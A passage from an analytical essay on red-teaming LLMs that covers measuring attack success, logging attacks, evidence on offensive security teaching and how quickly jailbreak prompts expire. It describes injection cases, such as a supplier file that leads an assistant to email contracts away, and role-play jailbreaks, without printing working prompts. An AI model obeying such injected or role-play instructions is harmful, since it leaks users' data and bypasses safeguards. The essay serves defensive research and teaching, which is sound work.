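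Repeated trials also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The testers have only one success in 20 from which to estimate how many wordings of this kind would work, and the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 24%. The MLCommons benchmark has the same problem because the researchers rewrote 24 prompts per harm many times, and replies to versions of one prompt are likely to be similar.

Testers should repeat each trial, since a model's answers to the same prompt vary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A report should give both the number of repetitions and the number of different prompts, because they measure different things.

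### Attackers who change their approach

Real attackers also learn from failure. If the assistant ignores one file, a supplier can change the next one, and an attacker who knows how a filter works can write around it. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures how well the defence handles those attacks. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that defences which stopped nearly all automated attacks did far worse against people who spread an attack over several messages.

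The testers should therefore attack the defended system as someone who knows about the defence would. The company should tell them which filter it uses, give them a fixed number of attempts and let them revise their attack after each one. They should record these conditions with the result, because "no success in 200 attempts" is stronger evidence that the defence works if the testers were adapting than if they were working through an old list.

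Programs can do some of the revising. The Illinois News Bureau's *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods* describes a program, built by University of Illinois researchers, that adjusts its tests to the security of the model being tested. But results from adaptive tests are harder to compare because each system faces different attacks. A fixed set is better for ranking systems or checking whether an update made a system worse. Cisco, which sells security products, suggests publishing success rates for single-message and multi-message attacks together, and having a person review any model for which the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

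Adaptive testing can be simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often work as well as attacks that use a model's gradients, and sometimes better. They advise testers to start with simple methods and to combine weaknesses across the whole system, as real attackers do.

### Repairing the class and testing again

A fix can address the particular attack or the reason it worked. One of Microsoft's cases involved an application that processed videos with an outdated component. An attacker could use a specially made video file to make the server contact internal resources. The developers updated the component, which removed the known flaw. They also moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

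At the company, a filter for the wording that succeeded would be the equivalent of the update. Stopping the assistant from sending email after it has read a supplier's file, or having a person approve each message, would be the equivalent of the isolation. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like David C, tell developers to expect some injections to succeed, so restricting email matters more than the filter, though the company may well want both.

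Red-team work often ends once a problem is found. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and then verify that the fix hasn't introduced new ones. It describes red teaming without this follow-up as merely performative.

The retest should include the files that worked before, new files that exploit the same weakness, and ordinary harmless files. The old files show whether the fix stopped the known attack, and the new ones show whether it also stops other attacks on the same weakness. If six of 200 attempts succeeded before the fix and none of 200 afterwards, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the attempts were independent and the fix had no effect, all six successes would fall in the earlier batch only about 1.5% of the time. A drop from six to two is much weaker evidence, because a difference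 at least that large in the fix's favour would occur by chance about one time in seven.

The test should include harmless files because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose the company's filter catches every malicious file but also blocks 2% of harmless ones. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the staff will see about 200 false alarms for every real attack. They will probably start approving blocked files without reading them, including the malicious ones. The testers should measure the false alarm rate on real supplier documents, including unusual ones such as a security consultant's report that discusses prompt injection.

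The company should keep the result from before the fix. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that AI companies should publish safety evaluations from before and after they add protections, because the earlier result shows what the model could do without them. If someone at the company later lifts the email restriction for convenience, the old 3% is the best available estimate of the risk that returns.

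Attack and repair may take several rounds. Microsoft repeated the cycle when it trained its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work to end for any system.

### What the record has to contain

A course can teach nearly all of this without printing an attack. The 60-day self-study course that includes the lesson on planning tries to do this. Its introduction, *How to Use This Track*, says that the lessons cover categories of attack and defenses against them, but never operational recipes for misuse.

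*Coverage & Attack-Success, Measured*, the lesson after the one on planning, extends the rule from teaching to record-keeping. Students run and adapt a short program that stores each attempt's category and outcome, calculates success rates and lists untested categories. The lesson says that the text of an attack "adds risk to your log and nothing to the metric".

This is correct as a statement about counting, since six successes in 200 attempts make 3% regardless of what the files contained. The lesson also correctly treats an untested category as unknown rather than as a pass. It could go further, because a category with no successes in three attempts is hardly better known. The Wilson interval for zero out of three reaches 56%. The lesson's suggested threshold for calling a category weak, a 50% success rate, is much too high for an assistant that can email contracts, given what a persistent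 attacker can do with a 3% success rate.

The claim fails once someone doubts the number, because another team can't repeat a test recorded only as "indirect injection, succeeded". Nobody can check the judge without the reply and at least the request behind it, and a judge with error rates like those in the MLCommons benchmark needs checking. After a fix, nobody can run the most basic retest, which is to try the successful attack again. Microsoft's scheme allows for this by including both the technique and the procedure, defined as the steps needed to reproduce the attack.

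Even the categories can cause trouble later, because classification schemes differ. MLCommons has four families of jailbreak, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* has five categories that may overlap. A team that changes schemes will have to reread the old attacks to reclassify them. Giving each wording an ID number would show whether six successes came from six wordings or from one, without revealing any text.

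Stored attacks can also be useful to people who weren't involved in writing them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a set of 995 test items drawn from conversations in which people tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave. Researchers at Stanford have used these items to test 81 models. A log of categories and outcomes would have recorded how the original model performed, but nobody could have used it to test another model. Gray Swan likewise gave the laboratories that sponsored its contest the full set of attacks so that they could build tests from it.

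The course is less strict in practice than its slogan, which describes only the report that managers read. The lesson that tells students to boast of never storing an attack also tells them to keep the raw prompts in a secured store, and the planning lesson puts a pointer to that store in every log entry. This is sensible, and MLCommons similarly withholds its prompts from the public and keeps them for authorised reviewers.

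A more serious weakness of the exercise is that students may invent the outcomes they put into the program, so they can finish it without reading any replies or deciding whether an attack succeeded. A later week covers measuring harm and wrongful refusals, but this lesson teaches students how to calculate a success rate, not how to question one. They could do both with a harmless instruction, such as one that makes a practice assistant end its reply with an agreed word. Each student could run the assistant with and without the instruction, compare judgements with a classmate, repair the assistant and run the same files again.

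## Whether practising attacks makes better defenders

Many security teachers try to make their students better defenders by having them attack systems. They usually argue that defenders must anticipate attackers, and that people learn to do this by attacking. This argument and most of the research on it predate LLMs.

RWTH Aachen, a German technical university, held a three-week summer school on the principle that students learn to defend systems by practising attacks. In *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security*, Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues (2005) describe a consensus that universities should teach lasting fundamentals rather than the details of current technology. They complain that this often produces courses that are too theoretical or out of date, and argue that students need practical experience of how security systems fail.

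A course that teaches lasting fundamentals can still go out of date, because teachers explain them with examples that age. A student who has seen injection only in databases, for instance, might look for the LLM equivalent of a parameterised query, which doesn't exist.

### How much defenders need to anticipate

Some defenders need to anticipate attacks in more detail than others. At the company whose assistant reads suppliers' files, a developer can restrict the assistant's use of email without guessing how a malicious file would be worded, but a tester has to write such a file. Both need to know the kind of failure involved, but only the tester needs practice with working attacks.

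Defenders also do work that attackers never do, such as restoring a system after a break-in. Kranch (2019), in *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, examined how much offensive and defensive teaching overlap. He took 135 core concepts from three frameworks for cybersecurity education and set aside 19 that a teacher could add to any course, such as communication skills and legal matters. He then checked offensive and defensive teaching materials, including a textbook, commercial courses and hacking games, to see which of the other 116 concepts each kind covered.

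Offensive teaching covered 103 of the concepts and defensive teaching 110, with 97 in common. Offensive teaching covered 35 of the 38 concepts listed for a first course, compared with 33 for defensive teaching. Defensive teaching covered 43 of the 44 concepts listed for students finishing a degree programme, compared with 37 for offensive teaching. Both dealt with reverse engineering and recovery from a breach, but offensive courses went further into reverse engineering and defensive courses went further into recovery.

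These figures come from one person's classification of teaching materials. No students took part, so the figures don't show whether anyone learned the concepts. Kranch also left out materials that clearly mix the two approaches, although many teachers would choose a mixture.

Kranch nevertheless concludes that offensive techniques are the best way to teach cybersecurity, even to future defenders. Since the coverage is so similar, his case depends on motivation. He argues that attacking does more to make students curious, persistent and willing to keep learning, and he cites research on the benefits of games in education. In a capture-the-flag contest, for example, students earn points by finding hidden pieces of information, usually through an attack. But he also describes cyber defence exercises, in which teams protect a network and may not attack anyone. These exercises are games too, so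 defensive teaching can offer the same benefit if it comes from playing a game.

His argument for practising attacks gives little support to a course built on ready-made attacks, because he expects today's tools and techniques to be obsolete within a few years. He says that "training a specific tool or technique will not suffice".

### Two courses at Aachen

Martin Mink, who helped write the Aachen report, tested this belief for his doctorate at the University of Mannheim. *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009) compares two three-day courses held at Aachen in March 2007. More than 100 people applied for 48 places. Mink used a written test to divide the accepted students into two groups by prior knowledge, then assigned each student at random to an offensive or a defensive course. He didn't tell them that they were in a study or that there were two versions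 of the course. Judging from his percentages, 22 students completed the offensive course and 21 the defensive one.

Both courses had the same lectures, each followed by about an hour of exercises. In the Unix unit, the offensive group practised removing the traces of a break-in and the defensive group practised looking for them. In the software unit, the offensive group exploited programming errors, while the defensive group read source code and corrected it.

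But the two groups' exercises overlapped a great deal. Both groups ran a password cracker and installed a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. Mink couldn't devise a sensible defensive exercise on web applications, so both groups attacked a practice application. Both groups only defended in the firewall exercise, because he couldn't devise a sensible attack for it. His trial therefore compared more attack practice with less, and didn't include students who never attacked.

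The main measure was a 15-point practical test of defence. Each student had to find and repair 12 planted flaws on a Linux computer, then complete three configuration tasks. Students also took a 41-point knowledge test before and after the course.

| Measure | Defensive course | Offensive course |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test, all students | 5.70 | 6.11 |
| Practical test, little prior knowledge | 5.45 | 5.41 |
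| Practical test, more prior knowledge | 5.96 | 6.82 |
| Knowledge test, before and after | 19.9, then 25.5 | 19.6, then 28.2 |
| Students who called their own computer insecure | 14% | 36% |

The offensive group scored 0.41 points higher on the practical test. If the two courses worked equally well, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 53% of the time (p = 0.529). The courses may still have differed, because Mink's confidence intervals allow a true advantage of up to about 1.7 points for the offensive course or 0.9 points for the defensive one. A study would need roughly 400 students in each course to detect a difference of 0.41 points reliably.

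The lead came entirely from students who already knew something about security. Mink suggests that defensive teaching may suit beginners and offensive teaching more advanced students, though this pattern could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.489). Kranch believes that offensive teaching suits beginners, but neither has strong evidence.

The knowledge test showed a clearer difference. Scores rose by 43.85% (about 8.6 points) in the offensive course and 27.88% (about 5.6 points) in the defensive one. Mink did not test this difference for significance, but judging by the intervals he gives for the final scores, the offensive group's lead of 2.7 points is close to the usual threshold. Curiously, the offensive group was hardly any better at repairing a computer.

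Mink also compared the order in which students found the flaws. The offensive group tended to search for malicious software earlier. It also found a planted sniffer, a program that records network traffic, sooner and more often, although it was the defensive group that had practised detecting sniffers. Mink suspects that attacking had given students a better sense of which threats to expect. The sniffer result is probably his most interesting evidence, because a detection method only helps someone who thinks to look. But the defensive group found weak passwords and unneeded network services sooner, and Mink didn't test whether any of these differences were due to chance.

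He also found that both courses raised students' awareness of security slightly, with the offensive course's gain larger by about 0.7 of a point on a 36-point scale. He reports this as a 45.7% larger gain, which makes the difference sound more impressive than it is.

The comparison was also seriously flawed because the defensive course came first. Computers crashed and ran out of disk space that week, so lectures started late, exercises were shorter and the teachers sometimes had no time to go through the answers. When they taught the offensive course a week later, they knew how to prevent most of the delays and were more practised at giving the lectures. They also knew which result Mink expected. Any of this could have helped the offensive group, including on the knowledge test. Mink discusses these problems and concludes that his data neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

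Mink ran the courses again in 2008 and separated them more clearly, for example by giving password crackers only to the offensive group, but he had not finished the analysis when he submitted his dissertation. Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, again report a tendency in favour of the offensive approach. Hynninen, in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, says that this approach "has been demonstrated to lead to better learning results", but Mink's results do not support such a strong claim.

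### Building a defence and breaking it

Teachers often say that practising attacks gives students a "security mindset". Cappos and Weiss (2014), in *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors*, define this as the ability to think about how systems fail and how to trigger those failures. It includes questioning assumptions, such as those a user makes about a web page that asks for a password. They note that students usually encounter this mindset late in a degree, because most attacks require detailed knowledge of memory, networks or databases. Their assignments, for students at New York University and Evergreen State College, require very little of this knowledge.

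Each student first builds a reference monitor, which is code that allows or refuses a program's requests to use a protected resource. In one version of the exercise, the monitor must stop programs from creating a file that begins with the letters "MZ", an old marker of executable files. It must block every way of doing this, allow all other writing and avoid slowing the system down. Students receive a sample monitor that catches only the most obvious attempt.

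They then read one another's code and write programs to defeat it. In the last part, which not every school has used, students receive an attack that beat their own monitor. They classify the mistake that let it through and repair the code.

About 80% of students wrote a monitor with a flaw that a classmate could find, and most instructors who tried the assignment made mistakes too. A lecture could hardly give students this feedback, since most of them presumably thought their code worked. The exercise also needs no published attack, because the targets are new each time and students have to work out the attacks themselves. By classifying the mistake, students then connect one successful attack to the broader class of failure behind it.

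This is a stronger argument for practising attacks than the idea that defenders should collect them. Cappos and Weiss do say that "the more attacks one knows, the better" when defending a system. That advice is reasonable if it means knowing more kinds of mistake, but less convincing if it means knowing more wordings of a prompt injection.

The evidence that students learned from the assignments is modest. In an introductory class in 2012, 51% of 57 students answered the main question correctly beforehand, and 84% of 38 students did so afterwards. Of the students who answered both times, 21 were wrong at first, and 16 of those were right the second time. Guessing among the three options would have produced about seven correct answers, so many of the 16 had probably learned something.

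However, the question asked only how a program reaches the operating system when a reference monitor is present. A lecture could have taught students that. On the other three questions, about access control more generally, the share of correct answers rose from 47% to 61%, from 37% to 53% and from 74% to 76%. None of the four questions asked students to find a weakness in an unfamiliar system, which would have been a better test of a security mindset.

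### Lessons about LLMs

Research on teaching LLM security is newer and mostly weaker in design. In a two-week graduate module described in January 2026, 16 students attacked a document-retrieval system running on open-source models. They tried to get past the models' safeguards and extract private data. They averaged 88% on a quiz at the end, and 90% said they felt more confident.

A quiz at the end doesn't measure how much of the 88% the students already knew. Confidence is also a questionable measure, because an overconfident defender may stop looking for weaknesses too soon. At Aachen, the students with more attack practice were more likely to call their own computers insecure, and that doubt may be more useful to a defender than confidence.

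Students can also become more aware of LLM risks without practising attacks. Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Prompting*, studied an introductory computer science course at Virginia Tech that included lectures on the risks of LLMs. Students saw examples of harmful prompts and of models refusing them. They also built a chatbot with the personality of a figure from the history of computing, read about lawsuits over chatbots and children, and discussed professional ethics.

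The researchers asked students at the start and end of the semester what security concerns LLMs raise, and analysed 244 students' answers. By the end, more students mentioned data leaks, the collection of personal information and malicious use, and some now named prompt injection.

Students who can name prompt injection can't necessarily prevent it, and they might simply have remembered the term from a lecture. The analysis was also rather coarse. The researchers assigned at most two categories to each answer, so an answer with five good points would count for no more than one with two. The study shows that teachers can reach a large class without having it practise attacks, but it doesn't show how well those students would protect a system.

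A before-and-after study also can't show what would have happened with different teaching. Students might have learned as much from spending the same number of hours on something else, or picked up new ideas from the news and other courses. Answering a question once may also make them think about it and do better the next time. The university course that introduces the OWASP classes through practice attacks teaches both together, so even excellent results wouldn't show whether learning the classes or practising the attacks had helped.

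### Recognising the same weakness elsewhere

Most of this teaching is meant to produce transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a situation that looks different. Transfer matters a great deal in LLM security because students will work on systems that didn't exist when they took the course.

Hands-on practice doesn't guarantee better defenders. In a comparison with 28 participants, people who learned about SQL injection through theory and practical exercises gained more basic and applied knowledge than those who had only theory, but their gains on questions that required applying that knowledge to new situations were limited. They may have learned to handle the cases in the exercises without seeing how the principle applied elsewhere.

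In psychological studies of analogy, people often fail to notice that a new problem has the same structure as one they have already solved, but they tend to do better after comparing two examples and working out what they have in common. Seeing two examples one after the other may not be enough, because much of the benefit comes from comparing them.

A lesson on indirect prompt injection could compare the CV that tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate with the supplier's file that makes the company's assistant send an email. One involves hiring and the other stolen contracts, but in both, an outsider writes text that the model reads, and the system then does something the outsider couldn't do directly. Students who can explain this could go on to an assistant that reads calendar invitations and decide for themselves where to look for the same weakness. A third example, in which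 a user types a jailbreak into a chatbot, would help them see which attacks aren't indirect injection, since the attacker in that case is the user.

Students need to know what each attacker can write to and what the system can do, but not the exact text of any attack. Ten working prompts against the same chatbot might teach them less than this, because the prompts would differ mainly in wording. The prompts could still be useful if the teacher had students work out why all ten succeeded, but students have little reason to do so if they are only asked which prompts worked.

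Courses should also test for transfer, as Mink tried to do. One of his planted flaws was a harmless file with a name that a security scanner associates with a particular rootkit. Students had to open the file and realise that the warning was false, which tested whether they trusted their tools blindly. An LLM course could similarly give students a reply that an automatic judge has wrongly labelled a successful attack.

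### Whether the attacks need to be real and current

An invented example seems good enough for teaching a principle. Protecting files from the letters "MZ" has no practical use, yet most students and instructors found the task hard to get right. An invented LLM system also has some advantages over a commercial one, because students can see its instructions, change its permissions and test whether a repair works. With a commercial chatbot they can see only the reply, and the provider may change the model between lessons.

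Old attacks can serve the same purpose if the teacher also explains what has changed since. Otherwise, students may conclude that the problem has gone away, and the course would deserve the criticism that Dornseif and colleagues made in 2005. The teacher could have students try an old attack on a practice system, add the defence that stopped it and then look for another way to exploit the same weakness.

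People who test systems for a living have more to gain from practising current attacks, because they need experience with the defences companies use now and with changing their approach when an attempt fails. They may also find a real product more exciting than an exercise, though the studies here don't measure how much that adds to what they learn. A practice system with up-to-date defences could provide much of this experience, although publishing one is also a form of release.

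The argument for attack practice is therefore weakest as a case for printing attacks that work on systems in use. Even if attacking does make people better defenders, a course can include practice without printing such attacks. Attack practice also takes class time away from repairs, and the Aachen students complained that three days were too short and wanted at least five. Mink himself came to see offensive teaching as a complement to defensive teaching.

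### A comparison still to be made

No published study appears to directly compare teaching LLM security through classes of failure with teaching it through ready-made attacks. Mink's trial is the closest equivalent from ordinary computer security, but it compared attacking with defending, and both groups used working tools.

In a direct comparison, two groups of students would attend the same lectures and spend the same number of hours with a practice assistant. One group would receive working attack prompts, and the other would devise its own tests from a description of the weakness. Both courses should run at the same time, so that neither benefits from problems the teachers have already solved in the other. Adding a third group that only builds and repairs defences would show whether practising attacks helps at all.

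Afterwards, every student should work on a system that the course never mentioned. Markers who don't know which group a student was in could count the weaknesses found, check whether the repairs stop new attacks and count the harmless requests the repaired system blocks. They should repeat the test some months later, because the group given ready-made attacks may do well at first but fall behind when the model changes.

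Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one at Aachen. With about 20 students in each group and similar variation in scores, a trial would reliably detect only differences of nearly two points or more out of 15.

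## How long attack knowledge stays useful

An attack prompt can stop working within months on one system and keep working for years on another, and students may still learn something from a prompt that no longer works anywhere. This qualifies a common argument for teaching classes of failure rather than specific attacks. The argument is that exact prompts soon stop working and students learn little from attacks that no longer work, whereas the classes last.

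### How ChatGPT's first jailbreaks expired

The clearest record of jailbreak prompts expiring is now old. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts, took five from each of the 11 largest groups, and combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on subjects OpenAI's rules prohibited. They tested the combinations on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, from different dates.

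| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt | Same questions with no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 41.6% |

The last column is high because the model readily answered some of the questions, such as those about political lobbying, without any jailbreak.

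The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but by November 39 of the 55 succeeded less than 10% of the time. Plain questions succeeded four times as often as the prompts did. The model refused even when the researchers attached the 39 failing prompts to a harmless arithmetic question. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. The success rate for plain questions held steady, which supports this because it suggests that the model had not become more cautious about the subjects themselves. The safeguard seems to have recognised the wording around the question, and changing about 5% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%.

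A provider can also make a prompt obsolete by training the model to refuse it or by withdrawing the model. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can check whether the prompt would still work. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a company can update a separate filter much more often.

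In the 2023 study, the earliest of five highly effective prompts stayed online for over 240 days. Small groups of similar prompts circulated for 42 days on average and larger groups for 208. These figures measure how long people shared the prompts, not how long the prompts worked. People may drop a prompt because it has failed or because they have found a better one, and they may keep sharing one that no longer works.

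### Systems that nobody updates

Attack prompts expire this way only if someone maintains the system. Maple and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally patch a model with open weights. Its developer can publish a safer version, but copies of the old one stay on other people's computers and still have the same weaknesses. A company that builds a product on one version of a model and never upgrades also keeps that version's weaknesses.

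*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 73 jailbreak prompts on small open-weight models. Most of the prompts came from forums, public datasets and research papers, and some were variants written by hand. About a quarter of the runs timed out. Among those that finished, the prompts succeeded in 49 of 53 on a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 36 of 52 on a Llama 3.2 model and 8 of 55 on a Qwen 3 model. Prompts that usually work on one model may therefore rarely work on another of similar size. The study doesn't report how old the prompts were, so it can't show how long any of them had kept working.

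Large commercial models are harder targets for fixed attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four families of attack, counting a success only if at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful. The family that applies fixed transformations to a request had a success rate near zero on both models. Attacks that were revised after each reply succeeded most often.

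But newer models aren't always safer. Across the two families of attack tried on all three models, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. A single persuasive message, with no second attempt, worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. A teacher who had dropped this method as obsolete after testing it on Fable 5 would have dropped it too soon.

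General techniques can outlast exact prompts by years. The best-known jailbreak of early 2023 told ChatGPT to play a character who could ignore the rules. OpenAI blocked many versions of it, yet in the MLCommons benchmark of October 2026, attacks based on role play and templates were among the most effective. Those results come from open-weight models and from attack settings chosen for their success, so they are weak evidence about the best-defended products, but they do show that role play still worked as a technique.

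Comparisons between old and new studies are much less reliable, because researchers judge success differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks written in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when every reply without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the replies were actually harmful. Someone who found the first number in an old paper and the second in a new one could conclude that the attack had stopped working, although only the judging method had changed. The comparisons between versions of GPT-3.5 and between Claude models are more trustworthy because each comes from a single study that used one standard.

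### How a defender's knowledge ages

Defenders also rely on old attacks to recognise new ones. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly this knowledge goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% after nine months.

That is a serious decline for a company with millions of users, but the detector still recognised about 19 jailbreaks in 20. The researchers could also keep it up to date without new labels from people, by retraining it each week on its own verdicts. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. They attribute this result to how slowly the prompts changed.

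The same detector did badly on unfamiliar kinds of attack. It caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful replies from two automated methods absent from its training data. The researchers also built a second detector, which ignores how a prompt is worded, and it caught 51% and 79%. When a reply looks harmful, this detector replaces the harmful question in the prompt with others and checks whether the rest of the prompt makes a model answer those too. It was less accurate than the first detector on familiar jailbreaks, but its accuracy didn't decline over the ten months.

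The first detector works from a collection of examples, and the second from a definition of a jailbreak. The difference resembles the one between memorising prompts and learning a failure class, although students aren't classifiers. Someone who had studied the prompts of early 2023 would probably have recognised most of those used at the end of that year, but not a different kind of attack.

The drift may have been slow partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by taking 76 prompts from a website where users voted on jailbreaks and sampling ten a day, according to how many votes each prompt had or was gaining. As a result, the same popular prompts recur for months. The researchers also assumed attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Attackers who were would presumably have changed their prompts faster.

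### Why some kinds of failure last

In 2013 researchers showed that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier misidentify the object in it. People still find such adversarial examples in new systems. A common explanation is that a classifier learns the boundary between categories from a limited number of images, and there are so many possible images that some will always fall just on the wrong side. Developers can train the classifier on the altered images, which moves the boundary, but an attacker can then search for new ones.

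Jailbreaks persist for a related reason, which earlier work called "mismatched generalization". A request can be unlike anything in a model's safety training but still within what the model learned from its much broader first round of training, so the model understands the request without having learned to refuse it. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) narrow this idea to requests that mean the same thing in different forms. They define safety as fully generalised if a safe response to one form guarantees a safe response to every equivalent form.

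To test this, they wrote each of 4,136 harmful instructions in six forms, varying the language setting and whether the text arrived in one message or several. The meaning stayed the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the form. Models were more vulnerable to some forms than others. English made up about 43% of the web archive they used to choose languages, while each of the two rarer languages they chose made up less than 0.05%. Examples for safety training are probably at least as skewed toward English.

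This evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any run received a harmfulness score above zero. Nguyen and colleagues found very little harm in replies to attacks in less common languages, so the translation results may not hold for newer models or stricter judges. But the explanation doesn't depend on any one language. A developer can add the missing form to the training data, but people can express a request in too many ways for the data to cover them all.

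Refusal is also a matter of probability, since a model usually picks each word partly at random. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak and collected 100 replies to each. By the stricter judge's standard, the success rate was 50%. Patching particular jailbreak prompts can't fix this, because these requests didn't use one.

Prompt injection has a different cause. The model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, and neither retraining nor filtering separates them, which explains why injection has persisted through every model release since Willison named it in 2022. If someone designed a model that kept instructions and data apart as reliably as a parameterised query does, injection would largely disappear from systems built that way. It might linger elsewhere, as SQL injection has because some programmers still write code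 without parameterised queries.

### Shelf life at each level

| Level | What would end its usefulness | How long it seems to last |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Models that work in a fundamentally different way | As long as the current design |
| Failure class | A change in design or training that removes the cause | Years; over a decade for adversarial examples |
| Technique | Training or filters that cover the whole method | Very uneven; role play has lasted more than three years |
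| Recipe | An update that recognises the wording | Sometimes months on a maintained service, indefinitely on a downloaded model |
| Tool | For stored attacks, the same updates as for a recipe; for a program that searches for new attacks, a change in how it connects to models or a defence against its method | Longer if it can search |

The durations in this table are rough, and only the one for recipes on a maintained service is based on repeated tests of the same prompts.

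Published test sets also lose value because developers can train against the questions. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) assessed 26 language model benchmarks, covering general abilities as well as safety. They identified ways each benchmark could mislead its users, estimated how serious each problem was, and gave credit for precautions. For example, they rated the risk from letting developers run a test as often as they like at 0.8 out of 1. Restricting access makes the problem 70% less likely, so a benchmark that does this gets 0.56 points.

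On longevity, 24 of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less, and six of them scored zero. The exceptions were AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, with 75, and ARC-AGI, a private set of reasoning puzzles, with 52. Both keep test material secret. Anthropic's red-team conversations, the source of the items Stanford reused on 81 models, scored 5. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to the benchmarks' purpose, since academics are under pressure to publish data so that others can repeat their work.

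These longevity scores are expert judgements about precautions, not measurements of how long the benchmarks lasted. At least one of the assessors also helped to write AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with how quickly models had mastered seven of the benchmarks, but considered the sample far too small to draw conclusions. Their reasoning still applies to a course that publishes its attack prompts. If a company trains its model to refuse exactly those prompts, students will see them fail and may think the weakness has gone.

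### The cost of forty working prompts

Suppose a course prints 40 working prompts, and every three months half of those still working fail. Twenty would work after three months, ten after six, five after nine, and two or three after a year. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

A teacher who wanted to keep all 40 working could test them every quarter and replace the failures. That would take 20 new prompts a quarter, or 80 a year. If each one took two hours to find, test and explain, replacements would take 160 hours a year. With a half-life of one year, the course would need about 25 replacements a year, which would take 50 hours. The work would continue at the same rate, because the new prompts would stop working as fast as the old ones. With the shorter half-life, the teacher would also have published about 120 working attacks by the end of the first year, so keeping the course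 current also increases the risk of misuse.

Prompts don't expire this smoothly in practice. The average success rate in the 2023 study fell from 68.5% to 10.3% between the March and November versions of GPT-3.5, which happens to match a half-life of three months. But someone who had only the March and June figures would have estimated a half-life of more than nine years. A course's exercises could work for two terms and then mostly stop working in the week before an exam.

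Courses on failure classes also need updating, as the changes to the OWASP list show. But revising a few headings and examples once a year is usually enough, and a reader with last year's version is only slightly behind.

### What an expired prompt is still good for

The problem mainly affects courses that use live commercial products. A teacher who keeps a copy of an old open-weight model can run the same prompt on it every year with much the same result, because the copy receives no central patches, which also makes such models risky to use. The second premise of the shelf-life argument, that students learn little from an attack that has stopped working, is therefore weak, since the attack still works on the model it was written for and students can use it to study why it works.

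When an old attack fails, students can also learn something about the defence that they would not have learned if it had worked. They could run an old prompt on a newer model, then attach it to a harmless question, as Shen and colleagues did. If the model refuses both, the defence is probably reacting to the prompt's wording. Students can then predict that it will miss other attacks of the same class and block some innocent requests.

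Attack prompts are also safer to print once they have expired, although someone might still reword one or find an unpatched system. A teacher who wants an example of a type of failure has little reason to choose a current prompt over an expired one.

Some would argue that publishing an attack has the benefit of shortening its life, because companies fix what becomes public. People who write jailbreaks seem to believe that companies do this. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others to keep prompts off public sites so that companies wouldn't detect them, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

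The same study gives less support to the idea that companies respond quickly. The earliest and most widespread group of prompts first appeared on Reddit in January 2023, yet the 55 tested prompts, including five from that group, still worked about two-thirds of the time on the June version of GPT-3.5. The study also can't show that publication caused the later fix, since OpenAI could have found the prompts in its own records of user input. The researchers reported their findings to five organisations, but only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper.

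Even when publication leads to a fix, the fix may cover only the published wording, and it won't reach models people have already downloaded. A teacher who discovers a working prompt can seek the same fix through coordinated disclosure, without giving readers a working attack in the meantime.

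## When published detail helps attackers more than defenders

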